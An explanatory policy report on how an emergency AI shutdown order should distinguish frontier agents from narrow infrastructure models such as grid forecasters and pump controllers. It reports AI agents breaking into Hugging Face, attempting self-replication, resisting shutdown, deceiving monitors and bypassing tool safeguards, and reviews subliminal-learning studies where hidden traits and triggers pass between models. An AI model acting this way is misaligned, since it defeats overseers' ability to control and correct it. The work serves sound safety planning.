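# Which AI an emergency shutdown should target: frontier general models or narrow machine learning in infrastructure

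## What is an emergency AI shutdown, and what kinds of AI could it reach?

An emergency AI shutdown is a rapid, ordered stop of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meant to end or prevent a catastrophe. Planners mostly have in mind an AI system that no one controls any longer, or one that someone is using for a very large-scale attack. Lawmakers have begun to draft powers for such a stop, including in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

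An official who uses such a power has to specify in the order which AI to stop. The term "AI" covers large models that hold conversations and write software, as well as the program that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand and the one that adjusts the speed of a pump at a waterworks. An engineer told to stop "all AI systems" must decide, perhaps within minutes, whether that includes the pump program.

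### Emergency shutdown, halt and off switch

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that thinks the present course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction. People who don't share that view can still use its terms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes emergency shutdown as the capacity of authorities to "rapidly shut down and limit the harm from dangerous AI systems". Its examples are a data centre running a rogue autonomous AI, and an AI that a malicious actor is using for a large cyberattack.

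A halt is slower and wider than an emergency shutdown, and its main goal is to stop AI capabilities from advancing anywhere in the world. Governments would enforce it mainly by tracking the specialised chips that AI development needs, inspecting the buildings that house them, and limiting how many anyone may use for one model. A halt therefore deals largely with systems that nobody has built yet, while an emergency shutdown deals with systems that are already running. Barnett and colleagues believe that many of the advantages of narrow AI would remain available during a halt. They don't say the same about an emergency, and their last-resort measures for one include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

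*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide. The halt is the result of using that machinery. There is no literal switch, because powerful AI systems run across many computers with no single plug to pull, as Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

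In Barnett and Scher's scheme, a halt can have three stages: "acute risk mitigation", which includes an emergency shutdown; a pause of months to years to buy time; and a moratorium that might last decades. Governments could skip the first stage by agreeing to a halt before anything goes wrong. They could also survive an emergency, fix the immediate fault and carry on as before, which Barnett and Scher want planners to guard against. Barnett and Scher also expect an off switch to have levels, with stops of different lengths covering different activities, so an order could in principle be partial.

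In an emergency AI shutdown, a public authority compels multiple owners to stop their AI systems. Companies also routinely stop individual AI products, but then the people who stop the system already run it. For example, MuleSoft, a software firm owned by Salesforce, sells a tool that lets a customer halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Its responders pause suspicious activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

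How many AI systems a shutdown affects depends on how severe the emergency is. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses into three classes of severity. Against an AI that is working to escape human control, the mildest responses are closer monitoring, targeted isolation and using other AI systems as a countermeasure. The middle class cuts networks and denies the AI computing power. The most severe shuts down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and accepts catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. Targeted isolation can be limited to one model, but cutting power to a region stops every AI system there that lacks its own supply, as well as other equipment such as lifts and refrigerators. Responders can therefore choose which AI to target only while the emergency still allows a narrower response.

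### How a frontier model differs from a narrow one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls AI general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks, and narrow if its designers built it for one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the state of the art. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because newer ones have overtaken it.

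Modern models of both kinds are commonly neural networks that learn in the same way. A neural network consists of layers of small calculating units joined by connections of different strengths, and the numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly checks the network's output against examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the trained model to compute an output from an input.

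A trained model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. An order that bans training therefore prevents the next model but leaves existing ones running. A ban on inference takes existing models out of service, but they could be restarted because the files remain.

The two kinds of AI differ in what they learn from and how much computing their training takes. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, trained a set of forecasting models for the area of TransnetBW, the company that runs the high-voltage grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The models learned from records of past demand, together with temperature, sunlight, rain, wind, holidays and the time of day and year. Each model's only output is 96 numbers, the expected demand for each hour of the next four days.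 Training one took about 4 to 19 minutes on a single machine with one AI chip.

Developers of leading general-purpose models, by contrast, first train them on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The most accurate of the German forecasters trained in about twelve minutes. A run on 100,000 chips for three months uses roughly a billion times as much chip time. A real grid operator would keep many forecasters and retrain them often, but that would narrow the gap only slightly.

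General-purpose models also differ in what they produce. The same model can summarise a contract, write a program and explain a chemical reaction. Developers can also connect it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. It then works as an agent, pursuing a goal through many steps and choosing each step based on the last.

A system's internal design is a poor guide to how narrow it is. Hertel and colleagues got their best results for TransnetBW from a standard Transformer, the same type of network that underlies today's language models, so a shutdown order based on network type would cover demand forecasters as well as chatbots. Narrowness is also a matter of degree. Chronos-2, a larger model that Hertel and colleagues tested, only makes forecasts, but its developers trained it on time series from many fields, and it can forecast a new series without further training.

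Location is also only a limited guide to which systems are frontier models. The largest AI data centres of August 2025 held hundreds of thousands of chips and drew as much power as a small city, according to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to a book that argues for a halt. Satellites can easily spot sites that large. But running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so a model trained at one of these sites can run at smaller ones. Narrow models run almost anywhere, from a box on a factory wall to a rented server in a commercial data centre, possibly in the same building as a frontier model.

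### Who can turn a model off

If a model stays on its developer's servers, one telephone call to that company could, in principle, be enough to cut off every outside user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host can do: monitor usage, limit it, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Once a user has a copy, the developer loses all of those controls over it. The user can retrain the copy for another purpose, remove its safety features, build it into an agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Such changes are common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable the safeguards. Copies often pass through several people and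 countries, so officials may be unable to find out who has one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the best open-weight models are now considerably closer in capability to closed ones than they were, which makes the loss of control matter more.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching off a dangerous AI depends on three conditions. People must be able to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A model in one known data centre can meet all three. Barnett and colleagues call shutdown in that case relatively straightforward technically, but doubt whether it is feasible at all for a system that has spread across personal computers.

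Narrow models meet or fail these conditions for different reasons than general models do. A utility that runs a small model on its own equipment can switch it off at the plant, and quite possibly nobody else can. No distant company can stop that model, just as none can stop a downloaded language model, but officials can locate the utility and contact its duty engineer. The third condition is difficult here because the model may be controlling something that people need.

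### Six example systems

Definitions are easier to test on cases. The six below differ in generality, in location and in who holds the controls.

- System A forecasts electricity demand for a national grid operator and runs on servers that the operator rents from a cloud company. A close real counterpart is the cloud platform that Great Britain's system operator describes in NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), which has supplied wind forecasts since November 2024 and for which the operator is now developing demand models.
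- System B sets the speed of the pumps at a water utility, using a small model that learned from the plant's own records of pressure and flow. It runs on the utility's pump hardware and needs no internet connection to work.
- System C designs genetic sequences: a researcher specifies a property, and the model proposes DNA that might have it. It cannot hold a conversation, yet Bengio and colleagues list a model of this type, Evo 2, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt such models to many biological tasks.
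- System D is a small open-weight language model that somebody has downloaded to a local computer. It answers questions and drafts text there without any contact with its developer, who has no record of what this copy does.
- System E is an assistant in the control room of a power grid, where it summarises alarms and suggests next steps to the human operators. Each answer comes over the internet from a frontier model that another company hosts.
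- System F is a frontier model running as many agents at once in a single data centre, where the agents write software, carry out experiments and hand tasks to one another. The developer holds the weights and operates the service.

A and B are narrow under any of the definitions above. C is general-purpose under one reasonable definition, but it looks narrow to almost anyone who uses it. D is general-purpose but far from the frontier. E uses a frontier model for a narrow job.

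### Two ways for an order to go wrong

An order can also stop systems that pose no danger, a problem called over-inclusion. If an official cuts the power to a data centre to stop System F's agents, and the grid operator's cloud provider runs System A in the same building, the grid operator loses its demand forecasts too. An order can also affect more users than it targets. In June 2026, a US order about foreign nationals led to everyone losing access to two Anthropic models because, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the company could not verify nationality at scale.

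Under-inclusion is the opposite error, in which an order misses the dangerous system. Suppose the official instead tells every frontier developer to withdraw its hosted models. System F stops and System E loses its connection. But if the danger came from a modified copy of System D, the order does not affect that copy, and its owner can keep duplicating it.

How to weigh the two errors depends largely on what one thinks is at stake. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that false alarms could be costly and leave the right balance as an open research question, but they hold that if governments shut AI down too late, humanity loses. Anyone who accepts that will tolerate shutting down many more systems than necessary. But an overly broad shutdown could also harm people. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of power could directly affect life-support equipment for billions of people.

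The errors are also linked, because a broad order is hard to authorise. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know its side effects will be manageable. By the same reasoning, an official who expects the order to stop the waterworks may hesitate until the dangerous system has spread too far to shut down, so a plan that spares water systems could be more likely to stop it in time.

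## Are narrow systems dangerous in the way that calls for an emergency shutdown?

A shutdown order can safely exempt the program that runs a waterworks' pumps only if that program doesn't pose the danger the order is meant to stop. This is fairly easy to establish for most narrow systems, because they lack the properties that worry shutdown planners. Models that design proteins and genomes are harder to judge, because they are narrow in subject but could still help someone kill a great many people.

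### Five properties that make a model hard to stop

A model is misaligned if it pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. Misalignment alone is no emergency: a chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned, and nobody would cut the power to a city over it. Barnett and Scher locate the serious risk in systems that are "both autonomous and highly capable". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, surveyed written accounts of how people could lose control of an AI and drew eight properties from them. Some of the eight mainly explain how a model comes to be misaligned. For an official who has to decide what to switch off, these five matter most:

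- Broad capability. A model that can write software, read network diagrams and talk people into things has many ways around any single obstacle.
- Planning toward its own goals. The model works out a series of steps and changes them when one fails.
- Action through tools. It can run code, send messages or operate other programs, so its plans have effects without a person carrying them out.
- Self-copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines this as an agent setting up a complete working replica of itself, including weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. Once an AI can do this reliably, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, shutting down servers stops being effective.
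- Resistance to shutdown. A system that plans well enough has a reason to avoid a stop whatever its goal is, since it can't reach the goal while it is off. Deceiving the people who monitor it is one way to resist.

The properties are most dangerous together. Software that copies itself but cannot plan is an ordinary computer worm, and a model that plans but has no tools can only produce text for somebody to read.

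Researchers still disagree about how far frontier models have these properties. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for agency, self-preservation and strategic deception "weakly plausible", and the evidence for self-copying "speculative", because the only two studies of it conflicted. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models have the properties. The models studied are also out of date, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that frontier agents have since attempted to copy themselves in controlled tests. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, but that was five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

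Several groups have proposed "red lines" for AI, meaning capabilities that call for preventive limits. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), these include unauthorised self-replication, deception and power-seeking, which overlap with the five properties, as well as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. A person can use a model for either of these last two even if the model has no goals of its own.

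### The forecaster, the pump controller and the genetic design model

| Property | System A (demand forecaster) | System B (pump controller) | System C (genetic design model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad capability | No, it only predicts demand | No, it only sets pump speeds | Within biology only |
| Planning toward its own goals | No | No, engineers fix the target | No, it answers a request and stops |
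| Action through tools | No, staff or other software use its figures | No, it has one fixed output | No, a person must have the DNA made |
| Self-copying | No | No | No, though people can copy it |
| Resistance to shutdown | No | No | No |

System A computes its forecast and finishes, without choosing between actions. Its output is a row of numbers, which cannot start a second copy of the program. If the operator stops the program, the forecasts stop.

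System B needs a closer look because it acts on physical equipment without waiting for a person. Some pump controllers also compare schedules a few hours ahead, which is a limited form of planning. Uuk and colleagues cite a proof by Turner and others about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For most reward functions, the best policy is to keep a range of options available, which Turner and others treat as a form of seeking power. A pump controller that learned this way might well do the same, for example by holding the storage tank fairly full in case demand surges, which the utility would welcome. But the controller can only choose pump speeds, and none of them prevents an engineer from switching it off.

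Both systems can still fail and do harm. A forecaster that learned from mild winters may underestimate demand in a severe cold spell, so that the operator schedules too few power stations. A broken pressure sensor could lead the controller to run the pumps too hard and burst a main. People could die if a hospital lost its water. But the fault does not spread to other plants by itself or change tactics when engineers step in. The duty engineer switches to the fallback, and the system does no further damage. If hundreds of utilities had bought the same faulty controller, they would need something like a product recall, which can be urgent and still leave every other AI system running. (A hostile general model could also tamper with a controller, but the planning would then be the general model's.)

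### Narrow models that could help someone make a weapon

AI-enabled biological tools are the strongest objection to treating narrow systems as harmless. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe these tools as "narrow but highly capable" and warn that they could help with several steps in developing a bioweapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 such tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

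Some biological AI tools are more worrying than others. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that each needs its own follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. About three in five of the tools with high misuse potential are open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

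Researchers have already used AI to design viruses not found in nature, in a study published in *Science* in August 2026 and reported by Smithsonian Magazine. The viruses attack only bacteria, but Semafor's *Scientists unveil new AI-made viruses* (2026) notes that the same abilities could be used to make deadly pathogens.

Developers have tried to keep dangerous abilities out of these models by leaving out some training data. The developers of Evo 2, a real model of System C's type, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Excluding data looks like a weak safeguard once the weights are public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that retraining such a model may restore the capability that developers tried to keep out, and that some of it was present even without retraining. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026)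 describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion.

System C could therefore be far more dangerous than System A or B, but it is still a poor candidate for a society-wide stop because the danger is misuse. The model proposes a sequence, and someone who wants a weapon then has to judge which proposals are worth trying, get the DNA made, and do the laboratory work. Shutting down an AI agent can end a cyberattack it is carrying out. With a biological weapon, the model's contribution may be over as soon as the attacker has saved the design, and switching the model off months later does nothing about the pathogen.

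Shutting down narrow systems could even make an outbreak worse by taking away tools that researchers need to respond to it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

Specialists mostly propose standing controls on who can use which tools and data. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has a framework for "managed access", in which developers sort tools by risk, offer different tiers of access and check that users are legitimate. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would apply similar tiers to a narrow subset of new pathogen data and leave the rest open. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) matches particular hazardous capabilities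 to policy responses ahead of time, because no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances. An earlier RAND report, covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), lists nine mitigation strategies and describes the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable.

Many of the tools are open source, and neither access controls nor a shutdown order can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Where a company hosts the tool, a narrower response makes sense. The company can cut off a customer who seems to be designing a weapon, or withdraw the one tool that turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in tests.

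The answer is different when a frontier agent operates the biological tool. Experts in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that general models put biological knowledge within reach of more people, while specialised tools may extend what sophisticated actors can do. An agent using such a tool could combine these effects. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns that future agents may run parts of a biological workflow with little human involvement, which would make harmful activity harder to detect or interrupt. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may bypass or disable safeguards inside the tools. For higher-risk work, it suggests measures including extra authorisation, logging and human review, backed by screening of DNA orders. In an emergency of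 this kind, the agent would be planning and acting through tools, so responders should stop the agent first and cut its access to the biological tool.

### Narrow and general as ends of a scale

System C is also hard to label. Smith and colleagues call biological tools narrow, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts Evo 2 as general-purpose, along with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. Both descriptions are reasonable if "narrow" and "general" are two ends of a scale.

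A single scale may not be enough to describe agency. Uuk and colleagues adopt a scheme with four axes: autonomy, efficacy (how much effect a system can have on its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. System C is moderately general but has almost no autonomy, while System B does only one thing but may run unattended for weeks. They also cite Aguirre, who puts the danger zone where high autonomy, generality and intelligence coincide.

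An order that exempts everything "narrow" could thus exempt some of the most hazardous biological tools, and one that stops everything "general-purpose" could take AlphaFold 3 away from medical researchers. Barnett and Scher face this difficulty. Their example of AI that could continue during a long moratorium is narrow AI for biology and medicine, the field where narrow tools cause the most concern, and they don't say how to identify the systems that pose minimal risk.

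### When to stop a system that is probably harmless

In an emergency, an official will seldom be certain that a given system has nothing to do with the danger. A simple expected-cost rule helps. Let *p* be the probability that the system is involved, *H* the harm it could do if it stays on, and *C* the harm of stopping it. Then:

stop the system if *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C* / *H*.

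The ratio *C* / *H* is the break-even probability. *H* must be the harm that this particular system could do and that stopping it would prevent. If the official uses the harm of the whole emergency instead, and that harm is human extinction, then under the rule the official would have to shut down every pump and forecasting system in the country on the slightest suspicion.

The figures in this example for System A are invented but plausible. The grid carries 40 gigawatts. The model's typical forecast error is 2%, or 0.8 gigawatts, and the cruder fallback method's is 5%, or 2 gigawatts. If the operator holds reserve equal to the typical error, switching to the fallback requires another 1.2 gigawatts of power stations on standby. At $35 per megawatt per hour, that costs about $1 million a day, or $10 million for a ten-day stop. If corrupted forecasts could cause a blackout with $10 billion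 of damage, the stop breaks even when it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing that blackout ($10 million divided by $10 billion).

| Probability that System A is involved | Expected harm if it stays on | Cost of stopping it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $10 million | Leave it on |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $10 million | Leave it on |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $10 million | Break-even |
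| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $10 million | Stop it |

The threshold is surprisingly low for national infrastructure because a decent fallback makes the stop cheap, so even a modest suspicion would justify it. But the threshold depends on circumstances. Many operators would want to cover errors larger than the typical one. If this operator held enough reserve to cover three times its typical error, the extra reserve would be 3.6 gigawatts, costing $30 million, and the threshold would rise to 3 in 1,000. In a cold spell with no spare power stations, the operator could not buy the reserve and might have to cut off customers. If that did $1 billion of damage, the official should leave the forecaster on unless the probability exceeded 10%.

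If stopping System F, the data centre full of frontier agents, costs $1 billion and it could do $1 trillion of harm, its break-even probability is also 1 in 1,000. On these numbers the two systems differ only in *p*, which the five properties help to estimate. If the emergency is an AI escaping control, System F's *p* is well above the threshold. A forecaster with none of the properties could be involved only if something else had tampered with it.

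Nobody will know *p* precisely. Uuk and colleagues therefore avoid exact probabilities and rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific consensus does not justify postponing action against irreversible harm. That principle doesn't settle whether to stop a waterworks, because the deaths that follow from stopping it are irreversible too. The official needs to judge only whether *p* is clearly above or clearly below the break-even point. A utility can estimate *C* and *H* for each of its systems in advance, for both good and bad weather, so that only *p* is left to judge during the emergency.

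## When would a dangerous general model make it necessary to stop narrow systems too?

A forecaster or pump controller that is harmless by itself could still become part of an emergency if a dangerous general model can send it commands, supplies its data, or wrote its code. An operator can usually cut off the commands or data and leave the narrow system running. This is less disruptive than stopping the system, so under the break-even rule a weaker suspicion is enough to justify it. Code is harder to deal with because it stays in place after the general model is shut down.

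The examples below assume that the dangerous model is System F, the frontier model running as many agents in one data centre.

### Command

System F could operate a waterworks' pumps only if its messages could reach the pump controller (System B) and the controller accepted them. The controller usually checks for credentials, the passwords and digital keys that show who may change a machine's settings. A model might have credentials because the utility gave it an account, perhaps to tune the pumps overnight, or because it broke in and obtained them. System B can work without an internet connection, but it may have one so that the manufacturer can service it remotely.

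Engineers can check most of this before any emergency. They can list every outside connection and every account that can change a setting, and note whether each account belongs to software or a person. Logs will help during the emergency, although a capable intruder may have altered them.

The utility normally only needs to disconnect the controller from outside networks, cancel the old credentials, and compare the controller's program and settings with a stored copy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes disconnection and withdrawal of permissions as practical and effective in many settings where a model runs on known infrastructure. The controller itself has to stop if somebody has changed its program and the utility has no clean copy, or if engineers can't separate it from the outside connection. Staff would then run the pumps by hand or at a fixed speed.

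The utility also has to decide when to reconnect. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an AI from acting freely, from threat neutralisation, which removes it. If responders only contain the AI, it may restart from hidden copies once they restore the networks. A waterworks that can run its pumps locally should therefore stay disconnected until the authorities confirm that the threat is gone.

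A dangerous model can also act through a person. An operator who trusts the advice of System E, the control-room assistant, can open a breaker that the assistant can't open itself. If System E runs on the same model as System F, the control room should shut down the assistant and return to written procedures, but the grid's other software can keep running.

### Data that a narrow system works from

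System A, the demand forecaster, might use weather figures that a general model has collected and cleaned. If those figures are wrong, the next forecast will be wrong, even though nothing inside the forecaster has changed.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of this kind in an image generator. The generator uses a language model to turn a written request into numbers, and a second model draws a picture from those numbers. The researchers replaced the language model with one that had a hidden preference for cats and left the second model unchanged. For the request "My favorite cute creature", the share of cat pictures rose by 8.9 percentage points. Hidden preferences for colours or art styles had almost no effect, so only some of the language model's preferences carried over to the pictures.

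The fault lay entirely in the upstream model, so restoring the original would remove it. The grid operator can do the equivalent by taking its figures directly from the weather service and the meters. It can then compare each forecast with the demand that follows.

### Data that a narrow system learned from

Training data is more troublesome because its effects remain in the weights after the connection is gone, and they may not be visible in the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to it. They published the work in *Nature* in April 2026.

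Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to prefer a particular animal or tree. They then trained a "student" model on number-only data that this "teacher" had generated. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The preference also passed through computer code. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one of these students, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity.

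Later experiments transferred more than simple preferences from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5% of such requests and for none with a man's name. In another test, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at computer chess. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training.

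*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) is closer to the case of a controller that learns from a general model's logs. A student agent picked up its teacher's unsafe habit from records of safe tasks, even after the researchers had filtered those records for suspicious words.

An operator therefore can't clear a set of training data just by reading it. The training method also affects how strongly a preference passes from one model to another. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time when training could adjust all its weights, and 87% when training could adjust only a very small add-on. With 500,000 sequences, the preference transferred strongly under both methods.

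### Why the starting model matters

In the original experiments, traits passed mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to prefer owls shifts the teacher's internal calculations, which leaves slight traces in the numbers it produces. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar shift. If the student is a copy of the same model, that shift also produces a preference for owls. A different model represents concepts differently, so the traces mostly don't pass on the preference.

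Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, studied a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has one set of outputs that identifies the digit and another set with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student learns only to copy the teacher's meaningless outputs when both receive random noise, yet it becomes much better than chance at recognising digits. In a simplified case with one training step each, the change in the student's digit scores is roughly:

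change ≈ *a* × *M* *M*ᵀ × *d*

Here *d* is the change in scores that would reduce the error fastest, *a* is a positive number that depends on the sizes of the two steps, and *M* is a matrix that describes how training on the meaningless outputs affects the digit scores. Multiplying *d* by *M* *M*ᵀ can shrink or turn it but can't reverse it, because the result's overlap with *d* equals the squared length of *M*ᵀ*d*, which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the right answers or stays where it is. This is guaranteed only if the two networks started with identical weights, because otherwise the two factors don't match.

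Li and colleagues' digit experiments support their claim that a shared start is a strict prerequisite, but the claim is too strong for language models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, using two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the runs in which a student favoured the animal more than any student in a comparison group did.

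| Teacher and student | Runs above the whole comparison group | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually weak, although one run between differently initialised Pythia models produced a rise of 61 points. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. With that method, a preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching pairs. But the method requires two models with largely the same vocabulary.

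### What this means for a small forecaster

System A has no vocabulary. If it resembles the German demand forecasters described earlier, it began with random weights, so it shares no starting model with System F. None of these experiments tested a forecaster. The digit network is probably the nearest comparison, and in that experiment the effect required a shared starting model.

It is also hard to see what harmful trait the forecaster could acquire, since a demand forecast can't express a preference for owls or a wish to avoid shutdown. But the forecaster could learn a numerical error. If a general model filled gaps in the demand records with values that were 3% too low, the forecaster might predict too little demand, as it might if the same error came from any other source. If the false values covered only severe cold spells, checks on ordinary days would miss the problem, so engineers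 should also test the forecaster on past cold spells, using original meter readings.

If they find an error, or can't rule one out, they can retrain the forecaster from those readings in minutes. Checking the records would take longer, but the grid operator could use its fallback forecast in the meantime. Briefly stopping one forecaster causes little disruption, and there is no reason to stop forecasters that learned from other data.

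The operator should take a narrow system out of service and use a model of different origin if the system was made by retraining System F's model, or another model built from the same starting weights. The strongest results on subliminal learning would apply directly to such a system, even though it might look like a simple forecasting or control product. To make the switch quickly, the operator needs a record of each system's starting model and the source of its training data.

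### Authorship

General models now write a lot of software, including programs that train other models. Feng and colleagues, for example, used AI tools, mainly Claude, to write code and to launch and monitor the experiments in their study of hidden influence. An emergency order covering every program a general model had helped write would stop a great many ordinary systems, possibly including some that responders need.

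Operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, is a less clear case. The equipment often stays in service for decades, so much of its code is older than today's language models, though newer updates and configuration files may well include AI-written code. Operators usually buy the software from a vendor and can't tell from the finished program who wrote it, so most don't know how much came from a general model. Even if they knew the share, they couldn't tell from it whether any of the code was harmful.

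AI authorship is a reason to act only if the code contains a harmful fault or a hidden function. A hidden function could give System F a way in later, which would amount to a command link, and disconnecting the controller would block it. But a hidden function could also wait for a date or a certain sensor reading and then act without outside contact, and disconnection would not prevent that. The French-speaking student is a small example of how ordinary tests may miss such a trigger, since a tester who used only men's names would have found nothing wrong.

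The vendor's records should show which model contributed to each release, and when. Engineers can then review the changes, test the program on a simulator, or go back to a version from before System F existed. Restoring an old version is often quickest, but it may reopen security holes that the update had closed. If there is no trustworthy version and a fault could kill people, the utility should stop the software and run the equipment by hand. When many plants use the same suspect release, the order should name that release.

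The table applies these responses to the other five example systems.

| System | Possible link to System F | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A, demand forecaster | Agents prepared its inputs or training data | Use direct feeds, retrain if necessary, otherwise keep running |
| B, pump controller | An agent has an account that can change its settings | Disconnect it, replace credentials, check the program, keep running |
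| C, genetic design model | Agents use it as a tool | Block the agents' access |
| D, downloaded language model | Its developer trained it on System F's outputs | Stop it if it shares System F's starting model and can act through tools, otherwise test it |
| E, control-room assistant | It runs on the same frontier model | Stop it and use written procedures |

### The case for going beyond the model

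Some researchers think that an emergency response has to cover much more than the dangerous model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Other copies may be running elsewhere, and people or programs may already have acted on the model's outputs. Switching off the original can prevent further damage, but it doesn't stop the copies or reverse those actions.

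Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. His containment measures deny the AI these things. He allows that responders may not know which systems the AI is using, and warns that indiscriminate disruption may be necessary. He would have authorities take a measure only when the damage from the incident is on the scale of the damage the measure itself would do.

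This strongly supports being able to cut networks and power, but it gives little support to shutting down narrow models as a class, because all five items are physical resources or means of access. If a rogue model were running on the forecaster's server, responders would need to isolate or wipe that server, and the grid operator could run the same forecaster on another one. Barnett and colleagues likewise propose finding the hardware a rogue AI runs on, and tightening identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms so that it can't gather resources.

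Robots are a partial exception. A general model that could command a fleet of them would be able to act physically, and disabling the robots also stops the narrow software that moves them. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need regular cryptographic permission from infrastructure under human control, with the check built into their hardware. Responders could then withhold permission from that fleet. Without the check, they may have to stop every robot that takes instructions through the compromised service.

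### Circuit breakers

In some emergencies there may be no single model to stop. Gruetzemacher describes accidental losses of control in which many AI systems react to one another faster than people can intervene, for instance by competing for energy or money. Narrow systems could be among them. If general-purpose agents began buying large amounts of electricity, simple bidding programs might respond by raising the price further.

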